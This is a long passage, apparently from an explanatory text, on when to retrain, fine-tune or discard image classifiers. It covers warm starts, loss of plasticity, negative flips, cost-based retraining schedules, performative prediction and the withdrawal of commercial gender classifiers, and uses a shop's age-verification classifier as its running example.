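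With enough computation to finish training, starting from fresh weights sometimes gives a better model than continuing from old ones. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image network on half of a data set until it fitted those images, then continued on the full set, which is called a warm start. They compared this network with one of the same design trained on the full set from fresh weights. Both fitted the training images almost perfectly, but on held-out images from CIFAR-10, the warm-started network classified 74.4% correctly and the fresh one 78.0%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%.

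The old weights were a poor starting point for the network, even after only a few passes through the first half of the data. A change in the distribution of the data does not explain this, since both halves were random samples of the same set of pictures, and the warm-started network had seen no less data. The warm start did little or no harm to logistic regression, whose loss has no poorer local minima to get stuck in.

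Ash and Adams found settings, such as larger training steps, that let a network started from old weights (a warm start) perform as well as one started from fresh weights. But those networks took as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with the old ones, so the warm start no longer gave an advantage. Standard penalties on large weights or overconfident answers didn't make warm-started networks perform as well as fresh ones.

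A cheap trick did better. Before each round of training, the developers multiply every weight by a number λ below 1 and add a little random noise:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

In simple networks, shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its predictions. Without shrinking, the new images have much larger losses than the familiar ones and dominate the early steps of training. Shrinking makes the influence of the two groups more equal. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later applied the method to fixed data sets, using λ = 0.4 and adding fresh random weights scaled by 0.1.

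Repeated updates can also make a network worse at learning new cases, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is distinct from forgetting, which means doing badly on old cases. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to tell two randomly chosen ImageNet classes apart. The tasks were equally hard on average, and each had 1,200 training images. Accuracy on new test images fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

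A second experiment is closer to an ordinary update. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time, keeping the old images in the training set. At each stage they compared this network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The network they had kept training did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate with all 100. By then many of its units, the small calculations that make up each layer, hardly ever responded to any image.

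Keeping the weights small helped, and so did shrinking them and adding noise. The team's own method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random weights at every step, and it removed the loss entirely in this experiment. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss worse.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the number of updates. Garg and colleagues continued training a CLIP model through seven time steps, and the network that learned CIFAR-100 fell behind only after its eighth stage. Seven good updates therefore don't show that a hundred would be safe. The 2,000-task test is at the opposite extreme, because each task was unrelated to the one before. A shop that updates its age classifier once a year on similar faces is much closer to the CLIP case.

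The amount of data matters too. Ash and Adams let their networks fit a small set of pictures completely, without the altered copies that developers normally add. CLIP models usually train on so many pictures that they never fit them all completely.

Two experiments on ImageNet show that this can't be the whole explanation. Garg and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on half of ImageNet and then on all of it, for long enough to test the effect of fitting the images closely. The continued network reached 80.8%, against 80.9% for training from scratch, and it still reached 80.0% when trained in eight stages. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) did nearly the same thing with half the images of each class, and its continued network had an error rate of 24.92%, against 23.65% from scratch. The gap was therefore 0.1 points in the first experiment and 1.27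 points in the second, although the data and the division were the same. The training recipes differed, and they probably matter as much as the decision to keep the old weights. Garg and colleagues, for example, returned to large training steps at every update and found that smaller ones gave worse results.

A compromise is to train on all the data and then fine-tune on the most recent part. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) compared 16 methods for cases where a model only needs to do well on the latest period, which has few labels (about 4,000 images in most tests). Training on everything and then fine-tuning often did well, and methods that followed the order of the periods did no better. The tests used artificial changes to small images and one real series of American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, which the models classified by gender.

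All these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers still disagree about what causes lost plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) takes a theoretical approach and cites explanations ranging from inactive units to the curvature of the loss. A developer can test more directly whether a particular network would do better if retrained from scratch by occasionally training a fresh copy on the same data and scoring both on the same new photos.

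### New errors on cases the old model got right

An update can lower a classifier's overall error rate and still introduce errors on cases the old model got right, which Yan and colleagues call negative flips. In their experiment with half and then all of ImageNet, training from scratch on the larger set cut the error rate from 28.58% to 23.65%. The new model corrected the old one's mistakes on 8.91% of the test images, but 3.98% were negative flips.

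Retraining can change a classifier's answers even without more data. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random weights, were both right 78.3% of the time but gave different answers for 10.4% of the test images. If the gains and losses balance, replacing one network with the other turns about 5% of all answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

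Continuing from the old weights reduced negative flips from 3.98% to 3.28%, but the overall error rate was higher. Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips further by adding a second loss, which measures the distance between the new model's outputs and the old model's. They gave this loss six times as much weight on training images that the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would copy the old model's correct answers more than its mistakes. When they retrained the same design, the added loss cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced negative flips to 1.70%, but every photo then has to go through all 16. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce these errors, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

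How much overall accuracy to give up depends on whether a mistake the old model didn't make is worse than one it did. A regular customer whom the till suddenly rejects may complain more than one who has always had to show a card, but selling wine to a 17-year-old is equally bad whether or not last year's model would have refused. If the labelling rule has changed, the new model also shouldn't copy the old model's answers where the old and new rules differ.

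### Stored templates that no longer match

Retraining can cause a problem for face verification systems that the age classifier doesn't have. These systems usually store a template for each person, a list of numbers that the network computed from an earlier photo, and compare it with the template of a new photo. The templates come from the layers before the final one, so recalibrating the system or replacing its final layer doesn't change them. Fine-tuning the earlier layers or training from scratch changes what the numbers mean, so the stored templates can't be reliably compared with new ones.

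Suppose an old network gives Ana the template (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1), while a new one gives Ana (0, 1) and Ben (1, 0). Each network separates the two people perfectly. But if the old templates are still on file, a new photo of Ana processed by the new network will match Ben's record.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, measured the effect with one network trained on half of a collection of celebrities and another trained on all of it. They set the threshold to accept one impostor in 10,000:

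| Templates compared | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.86% |
| New with new | 86.96% |
| New with old, trained independently | 0.0% |
| New with old, trained for compatibility | 80.59% |
| New with new, trained for compatibility | 85.58% |

The independently trained network was better than the old one but did not work with the old files. To make the templates compatible, the team froze the old network's final layer and attached it to the new network during training. An added loss penalised the new features whenever the old layer could not identify the right person from them, so the new network learned to produce features that the old layer could use.

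This let the new network replace the old one without recomputing the files and still do better than the old system, but its acceptance rate for genuine pairs was about 6.4 percentage points lower than that of the best new network with recomputed files. When the files were recomputed with the compatible network, the gap shrank to about 1.4 points. The method didn't always work. When the new network's templates could contain only positive numbers, it accepted 34.70% of genuine pairs in comparisons with the old files, and one change in the type of training loss also left it worse than the old system.

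Recomputing every template from the original photos, known as backfilling, gives the full benefit of a new network. *FastFill* (2023) notes that a mixture of old and new templates is less accurate than a complete replacement, and proposes an order for recomputing them that improves accuracy sooner. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) criticises compatible training for reducing the new network's ability to tell images apart. An agency that has deleted the photos cannot backfill, so it has to train for compatibility, convert the old templates approximately or ask everyone for a new picture.

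## When retraining is worth its cost, and when it does harm

Retraining costs money because it requires collecting labels, training and testing a network, and recomputing stored templates, but keeping an old model also costs money because it makes more mistakes. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add the two costs and look for the retraining dates that minimize the total.

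### The cost ratio

Suppose the shop plans ahead for T months. One retraining costs c, one mistake costs e, and the classifier handles N photos a month. The total cost is

c × (number of retrainings) + e × N × (sum of the monthly error rates)

Dividing by e × N gives a simpler quantity with the same best schedule:

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the monthly error rates), where α = c/(eN)

The cost ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN, the cost of a month in which every answer is wrong. With 20,000 photos a month and a cost of £0.50 per mistake, eN is £10,000, so α is 0.15 for a retraining that costs £1,500 and 0.5 for one that costs £5,000.

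Regol and colleagues' retraining cost c includes computing, experts' time, collecting and cleaning data, and the added risk of putting a new model into service. Much of this doesn't depend on the number of customers, but the cost of mistakes does. If ten shops of the same size share the classifier, a £1,500 retraining has an α of only 0.015, and retraining is worthwhile much more often.

### Losing one percentage point a month

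Let T be ten months. The classifier was trained just before the first month, its accuracy falls by one percentage point a month, and retraining restores it fully. By month 5 the old model's error rate is five points higher than a fresh model's. Retraining at the start of that month avoids those five points in each of the six remaining months, a total reduction of 5 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.30. Retraining at the start of month 6 gives the same total, 6 × 5 × 0.01. Retraining in any other month avoids less error, because an early retraining replaces a model that is still nearly fresh and a late one leaves few months in which to use the new model.

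A saving of 0.30 means 6,000 fewer mistakes, worth £3,000. One retraining is therefore not worth doing at α = 0.5, where it costs £5,000, but it is at α = 0.15, where it costs £1,500. Each further retraining adds less:

| Retrainings, at the best dates | Total saving | Saving from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
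| 10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

At α = 0.15, the shop should retrain once, because a second retraining would save only 0.10. The ten shops with an α of 0.015 should retrain five times. At α = 0.5, no number of retrainings is worthwhile.

The last result depends on the plan ending after ten months. If the shop keeps using the classifier indefinitely and retrains every n months, its average monthly cost exceeds that of an always-fresh model by α/n + 0.01 × (n − 1)/2. This excess is lowest when n is about √(2α/0.01), which is ten months at α = 0.5 and between five and six months at α = 0.15. A shop that looks only ten months ahead each time could therefore postpone a worthwhile retraining forever.

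Regol and colleagues also give an upper bound on the best number of retrainings:

best number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart, and it is 0.01 in the example. The bound allows two retrainings at α = 0.5, where the right number is zero, and six at α = 0.15, where the right number is one.

The bound is this loose because one step in the proof limits the saving from going from r retrainings to r + 1 only to L × (T − r)². For the first retraining, this limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1.00, more than three times the true maximum of 0.30. The proof in effect multiplies the greatest possible age of the old model by the greatest possible number of months left, but the two can't both be at their maximum for the same retraining. The bound lets the shop rule out retraining only when α is above 0.81, although retraining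 stops being worthwhile at 0.30. Regol and colleagues found a smaller gap on one of their artificial data sets, where the best schedule had no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but the bound guaranteed this only from 0.96.

When the retraining cost α is very small, the formula can also give a slightly low answer, because its result needs rounding up. At α = 0.005 it gives 9.3, which would allow at most nine retrainings, but ten is best because the tenth saves 0.01, more than its cost of 0.005.

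### Schedules, triggers and estimated costs

The shop in the example knows how fast its accuracy will fall. A shop that didn't know this would need a rule for deciding each month whether to retrain. The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, which works well if the data change steadily or at predictable times but otherwise leads to retraining at the wrong times. Yearly retraining would have been mostly wasted work for the kidney-injury model that Davis and colleagues monitored.

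A second rule is to retrain whenever a detection test raises an alarm. This responds to actual events, but the alarm goes off at the same point whether retraining costs £100 or £100,000.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, propose a third rule that takes the cost of retraining into account. They give the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If prices have changed for studio flats but not for mansions, a detection test may raise an alarm, yet retraining would hardly improve the answers customers get. Their method, CARA, therefore calculates the old model's loss on newly labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the ones customers are asking about, and subtracts the same weighted loss on the training data. The difference, which they call the staleness cost, estimates how much worse the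 model has become on the kinds of cases customers ask about.

CARA comes in three versions. The first retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining does, and the third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these with two triggers. ADWIN raises an alarm when an older and a newer stretch of data differ too much, and DDM when the model's error rate rises too far. The table shows the percentage by which each rule's total cost exceeded the lowest possible cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs, with the average number of retrainings in brackets.

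| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 17% (0) | 141% (0) | 189% (0) |
| Fixed interval, chosen by cost | 64% (7.8) | 5% (24.4) | 38% (17.1) |
| ADWIN trigger | 286% (20.0) | 86% (24.0) | 74% (43.2) |
| DDM trigger | 157% (11.6) | 100% (10.6) | 57% (26.0) |
| Staleness threshold | 8% (2.4) | 6% (27.7) | 26% (16.6) |

On the electricity data, retraining at a fixed interval and retraining at a staleness threshold both cost far more than never retraining. The fixed interval did best on flight delays, by a small margin, and on artificial data whose labelling reversed every ten batches. When all the queries came from one unchanging region of that artificial data, the fixed interval cost 105% more than necessary and the staleness threshold cost 16% more.

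The comparison favours CARA in one respect, because it measures cost with the same staleness estimate that CARA tries to minimise. Accuracy is a more independent measure. According to the abstract, CARA is more accurate than the triggers with fewer retrainings, but on average ADWIN was more accurate than every version of CARA on all three data sets. On forest cover, ADWIN reached 80%, against 66% for the staleness threshold. CARA retrained more and became more accurate when the retraining cost was low. Its average accuracy is low because it rightly stops retraining when that cost is high.

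The staleness cost can also overstate what retraining would achieve. In the example of minors who started wearing make-up, CARA would record a loss of 30 points on the affected faces, although retraining could recover only 20. Regol and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, pointing out that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult.

### Forecasting the errors of future models

To compare retraining now with waiting, the shop needs the error rates of future models on future photos. Regol and colleagues forecast these error rates from a short history of seven data sets and the models trained on them. They score each model on each later data set, which gives 21 error rates. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved.

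A forecast from 21 numbers is uncertain, so the method turns each prediction into a probability distribution between 0 and 1. It uses these to calculate one distribution for the total remaining cost if the shop retrains now, and another if it keeps the old model. It then chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile, the level that the cost would exceed only 5% of the time. After each period, the method refits the regression with the latest results. When the team compared medians instead, costs were slightly higher on five of the six data sets tested.

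The tests covered eight periods of use on seven data sets, two of them artificial. The team compared three kinds of shift trigger at two sensitivity settings, the three versions of CARA, and the best schedule in hindsight. The figures below combine errors and retraining costs over a range of α values, and lower is better.

| Data | Best shift trigger | Best version of CARA | Forecasting | Best in hindsight |
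|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Genuine or suspect reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Top critiques of video games | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Artificial, inputs move | 0.3893 | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
| Artificial, labels change | 0.0753 | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |

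Forecasting beat the best trigger on every data set and beat CARA on all but flight delays. The margin was too small to matter on the reviews. It was large on the animal photos, the only case with big image networks, but the team ran only three trials on the photos, compared with ten on the other data sets.

The electricity results show why triggers do badly. The best schedule contained no retraining when its cost was high (α = 0.9) and 5.6 retrainings on average when its cost was low (α = 0.1). The ADWIN trigger at its stricter setting retrained once on average in both cases, which was too often at the high cost and too rarely at the low one. Forecasting adjusted to the cost, retraining 0.1 times on average at α = 0.9 and 2.5 times at α = 0.1. But it still retrained too rarely at α = 0.1, where its accuracy was 75%, compared with 83% for the best schedule.

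Few organisations know α exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to start with. In a test on the video-game data, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate was far from the true value, and overestimating α was worse than underestimating it. The history is harder to supply, since a shop that has deleted its old models can't score them on later photos.

### Models that age at different speeds

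An assumption such as "one percentage point a month" can't carry over from one model to another, even on the same data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues combined four standard kinds of model with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations, each time training the model on a year of data ending on a random date and testing it, without retraining, on data from a random later date.

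Performance got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. On the same weather data, with the same training and test periods, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. In some cases the typical error hardly grew, but errors became much less predictable, so an average would have hidden the problem.

All these models predicted numbers, and the team scored them by squared error, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many classifiers lose accuracy. The paper also doesn't specify how large a rise in error counted. Squared error makes breakdowns look worse than accuracy would. A temperature forecast that is wrong by 50 degrees adds 2,500 to the total, whereas a classifier's wrong answer about someone's age adds one mistake, no matter how far off it is.

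A frozen model's accuracy can fall only if the photos, the people or the labels change. Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data can't fully explain, but they excluded only sudden jumps, and their data still changed with seasons and slow trends. Their results fit a simpler reading, in which the data change and the model determines how much accuracy falls as a result. Of two age classifiers with equal test scores, one that relies on hairstyles will probably lose accuracy faster than one that relies on the shape of the face.

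The shop should therefore estimate its monthly loss of accuracy from its own model's record, and make a new estimate if it changes to a different kind of network. If it must choose between two networks with similar accuracy, it can train both on photos from two years ago and see which does better on last month's photos.

### Approval as part of the price

In medicine, getting permission to change a model can cost more than changing it. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers in the United States may need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they significantly modify a device already on the market.

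With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer does most of this work at the start. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a further submission for each one.

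The effect on the best schedule can be large. Suppose a hospital classifier loses one point a month, as in the ten-month example, and each retraining costs 0.08 for the technical work and 0.42 for approval. Then α is 0.5, and the manufacturer never retrains. A plan removes the approval cost from each retraining, so α falls to 0.08. Two retrainings then save 0.40 and cost 0.16, so the plan is worth having if preparing it costs less than 0.24. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rule meant to protect patients from untested changes can also keep an outdated model in use.

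The advantage is limited to changes that the plan describes, so it doesn't cover changes that nobody foresaw. For example, a manufacturer can plan to retrain on scans from new machines and write down how it will test the result.

### Wrong labels and temporary shifts

Besides costing money, retraining can produce a model that is worse than the one it replaces, in which case retraining would be a mistake even if it were free.

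Retraining can do harm when the new labels are wrong. Suppose that out of 100 customers with a certain look, 40 are adults and 60 are 17. The current classifier labels them all "not adult" and is right about 60. The shop then has people judge ages from photos, and they mistake 36 of the 17-year-olds for adults. Their labels count 76 of the 100 as adults, so a network trained on them classifies all 100 as "adult" and is right about only 40. If the shop also uses these labels for testing, the new network scores 76% and the old one 24%, and an automatic system would install the worse model. Checking even a few dozen of the labels against documents would expose the error.

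Retraining in response to a temporary shift can do similar harm. Suppose a broken lamp raises the error rate by nine points for two months, which adds up to 0.18. That is more than α = 0.15, so retraining looks worthwhile. But if the shop needs a month to collect labels and train, the new network can prevent only 0.09 of that, which is less than α. Once the lamp works again, the new network may also be less accurate on bright photos because of forgetting.

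Retraining lowered accuracy in an artificial example from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. The labelled data moved in a repeating cycle, while the correct labelling rule and the cases the model had to classify stayed the same. A model that was never retrained got almost all of those cases right. Accuracy was 93% with the ADWIN trigger, which retrained 32 times on average, and 85% with DDM, which retrained 22 times. Each retraining used only the newest batch, so accuracy probably fell because the new models were trained on too little data from the region containing those cases. Keeping old data in the training set would probably have prevented most of the harm.

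Seasons are a common cause of temporary shifts. Vela and colleagues found that errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waiting times rose and fell over a year, although the original data showed no visible seasonal pattern. A trigger that reacts to a peak may start retraining just before the errors would have fallen anyway. Training on a short recent period makes the seasonal swings worse. When the team trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors became more strongly seasonal and peaked higher. A longer history covers more seasons but also includes more outdated cases, and the paper gives no general rule for choosing the length.

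### Decisions that shape the next data

Retraining can also go wrong when a model influences the cases it later learns from. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

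Write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with those weights. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[loss(f_θ(x), y)]

Ordinary retraining doesn't minimise this. It finds the best weights for the data produced under the current weights, but the new weights then change the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same weights.

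Whether repeated retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit, where the distance between two data sets is the least average distance by which one must shift cases to turn one set into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. The number γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

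ε < γ/β

With each retraining, the distance to the stable model shrinks at least by the factor εβ/γ.

A model with one parameter illustrates the condition. Suppose the shop estimates how old people look, on average, on their 18th birthday, and uses that age as its cut-off. It fits the number by squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The cut-off starts at 18, but the first new data give an average of 20. Teenagers respond to a higher cut-off by wearing more make-up. If each extra year on the cut-off makes 18-year-olds look half a year older, ε is 0.5, and successive retrainings give 20, 21, 21.5 and 21.75, approaching 22. If each extra year makes them look 1.2 years older, ε is 1.2, and the cut-off goes to 20, 22.4, 25.3 and 28.7 and rises without limit.

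Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. If a traffic model predicts a jam on one road, drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. The retrained model then predicts a clear road, and the jam returns. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so no stable model exists.

A stable model may still be a poor one, because it is only the best model for the data it brings about. The bank might lose less with a different model that led to lower interest rates and fewer defaults, but retraining isn't designed to find it. However, the paper proves that the stable model and the best model are close when ε is small and the loss curves strongly enough.

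These guarantees don't carry over directly to a face classifier, because the loss of a neural network doesn't have the required curvature in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this requirement with a different assumption about how sensitive the data are to the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the assumption that people respond to a new model at once and in full. They let the response also depend on the current state of the population, and some groups learn to adapt sooner than others. A two-week trial of a new cut-off could therefore look successful only because most teenagers hadn't yet heard about it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates these stability results to the retraining of language models.

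### Rejected customers who never get a label

A model's predictions can also affect which cases get labels for the next round of training. Suppose the shop sells wine on its website. Couriers check the ID of every customer the classifier accepts, so the shop learns their ages. Rejected customers go elsewhere, so the shop never finds out how old they were.

Consider the looks for which 60% of people are adults, so "adult" is the most accurate answer. Each month, 20 people with each such look try to order. The shop retrains monthly on the latest labels, and the new classifier keeps accepting a look only if at least half of those 20 people were adults. Each month there is about a 13% chance that nine or fewer are adults, in which case the classifier starts rejecting that look. Nobody with that look gets a label after that, so later data can't correct the mistake. After five months the classifier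 rejects about half of these looks, and after a year about 80%.

If the classifier makes the opposite mistake and accepts a look even though only 40% of the customers who have it are adults, the couriers keep supplying labels for these customers, so one of the next retrainings will probably reverse the decision. The classifier therefore becomes stricter over time, although the customers and the labelling rule stay the same.

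This would look like progress in the shop's records, because the classifier's accuracy among accepted customers rises once it drops the looks on which it made the most mistakes. Retraining more often makes things worse, since each retraining is another chance to reject a look permanently. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out either. If the share of adults in the labels for one look slips from 51% to 49%, all labels for that look disappear, so a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the data.

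Using several months of labels would slow the process but not stop it. To stop it, the shop needs some labels that don't depend on the classifier's answer. It could let a random tenth of the rejected customers order anyway, subject to the same check at the door, and count each of them ten times in training. With 20 people a month per look, that gives only two labels a month for each look, so the classifier may take most of a year to start accepting a wrongly rejected look again. Letting a larger share order would be quicker but waste more deliveries.

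At the tills, by contrast, the missing labels are for customers the classifier accepts. Staff check the documents of the people it rejects but sell wine to the others without a check, so the shop doesn't learn which of them were minors. To find out, it needs to check a random sample of accepted customers.

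## When to discard a model

Some faults remain however often developers retrain the model. The developers then have to either discard the weights and train a new network for the same task, or abandon the task and stop using any classifier for it, at least with those inputs or for that purpose.

| Reason | In the example | What has to go | What would allow a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old weights are a poor starting point | A network that learned the print pattern on identity cards knows little about faces | The weights | Training from scratch on better photos |
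| The developers obtained the data unlawfully | They kept customers' photos without permission | The photos and the weights | Photos they may lawfully use |
| The inputs do not carry the answer | A buyer's face reveals little about whom the wine is for | The task | An input that does carry it |
| There is no trustworthy gold standard | The shop wants to reject customers who "look dishonest" | The task | A source of correct answers that doesn't depend on looks |
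| People no longer accept the purpose | The council forbids face scans in shops | The task, in shops | A new decision by the council |

A new age limit doesn't belong in the table, because the shop still wants to know how old its customers are.

### Questions that more training can't answer

Suppose that 10% of adults' wine purchases are for minors, and that the share is between 8% and 12% for every kind of face. The most accurate classifier would always answer "not for a minor". It would be correct for 90% of purchases but catch none of those the shop is worried about. More photos would only make the estimate of each share more precise.

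Poor results from one network are weak evidence that the information is missing, as the tests on masked faces showed. Before giving up, the shop should train several kinds of model on plenty of labeled examples and consider whether another input, such as the contents of the basket, would help. If no model ranks purchases much better than chance and no one can suggest another input, the shop should drop the question.

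A missing gold standard is harder to notice, because the scores can look excellent. Suppose a security firm offers the shop a classifier for angry customers, trained on faces that paid raters called angry. The raters call every scowl angry, but of 100 scowling customers, only 40 are angry. The other 60 are short-sighted or thinking about their shopping. A network trained on the raters' labels classifies all 100 as angry, so it gets a perfect score against those labels but is right about only 40 people. Testing it on more labels from the same raters would give the same perfect score. The shop can't check these labels as it can check ages, because no document records whether someone was angry at the till.

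### The gender classifiers of 2017

Commercial gender classifiers were discarded in both ways within about five years. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a high share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

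The classifiers classified 87.9% to 93.7% of the portraits correctly. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of people each classifier got wrong.

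| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |

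(The 2018 paper calls its error rate one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" answers that are wrong. Its other figures only add up if the error rate is the share of women whom the classifier called men, and likewise for men.)

Microsoft's classifier went from about 56 mistakes on darker-skinned women to about four. Poor photographs can't explain the original errors, because the South African portraits were of even quality and showed people of many skin types, yet the classifier misclassified only darker-skinned women among them.

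Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks* quotes a statement to the researchers in which IBM said that its new service used different training data and had different capabilities from the one they had tested. IBM had been working on the new service for nine months, so part of the work predates the audit. None of the companies disclosed enough to show whether it had fine-tuned an old network or trained a new one. Either way, they replaced the old weights but kept the same task. Judging by the second audit, this was an effective repair for the errors the first had found.

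There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the improvement. The first paper described its collection of portraits well enough for others to rebuild it, so the companies could have tuned their models to parliamentarians. Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the second audit measured 16.97%, because IBM counted only answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident.

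### What the updates left unanswered

Buolamwini and Gebru also criticised the labels, including their own. All three products returned "male" or "female", and none of the companies documented whether this meant gender identity or biological sex. The researchers labelled the portraits by name, title (Mr or Ms) and appearance, so their gold standard was the gender other people perceive.

For most members of parliament these rules give the same label, so a classifier can score close to 100% without anyone choosing between them. For a transgender woman whom strangers take for a man, the label "male" is wrong under the identity rule but right under the perception rule, and an error rate of 0.5% on the portraits doesn't show which rule to use. For someone who is neither a man nor a woman, both available labels are wrong under the identity rule, whatever the model's weights. The developers could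 add a third label, but a face is poor evidence for it, and asking the person is easier and more accurate.

The perception rule does have a usable gold standard and suits some purposes. For example, a researcher who counts how often women appear in television news wants to know how viewers see the people on screen. The objection to the labels is therefore strongest when a company sells one classifier to customers with different purposes, as these companies did.

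In June 2020, after the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and shut down the service it had improved two years earlier. Microsoft kept selling face analysis until 2022, when it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire the features that purported to infer emotion, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Hill (2022) writes in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that Microsoft was accepting some of the criticism from activists and academics, who had argued for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive and should not be sold.

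Microsoft's reasons differed by attribute. For emotion, it cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the failure of the link between expression and feeling to hold across uses, regions and groups of people. For sensitive attributes in general, it said customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them a service. It did not say that its gender classifier was still inaccurate. A lower error rate does not prevent misuse and makes some misuses worse, because a club that wants to turn women away, for example, can do so more reliably with a more accurate classifier.

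Microsoft also withdrew age prediction, even though a date of birth settles a person's age. It objected to offering the prediction without restricting who used it or why, and didn't conclude that faces carry no information about age or that "adult" is a badly defined label. It kept the same capabilities for what it called controlled accessibility scenarios, in products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. A shop with one stated purpose, a legal duty to refuse minors and another way for adults to prove their age can defend using age prediction more easily than a general-purpose service can, but it still has to justify scanning every customer's face.

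The retirement was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the decision on emotion applied only to open-ended access through one product, Azure Face. For other systems that purport to infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment.

### The dispute over emotions in faces

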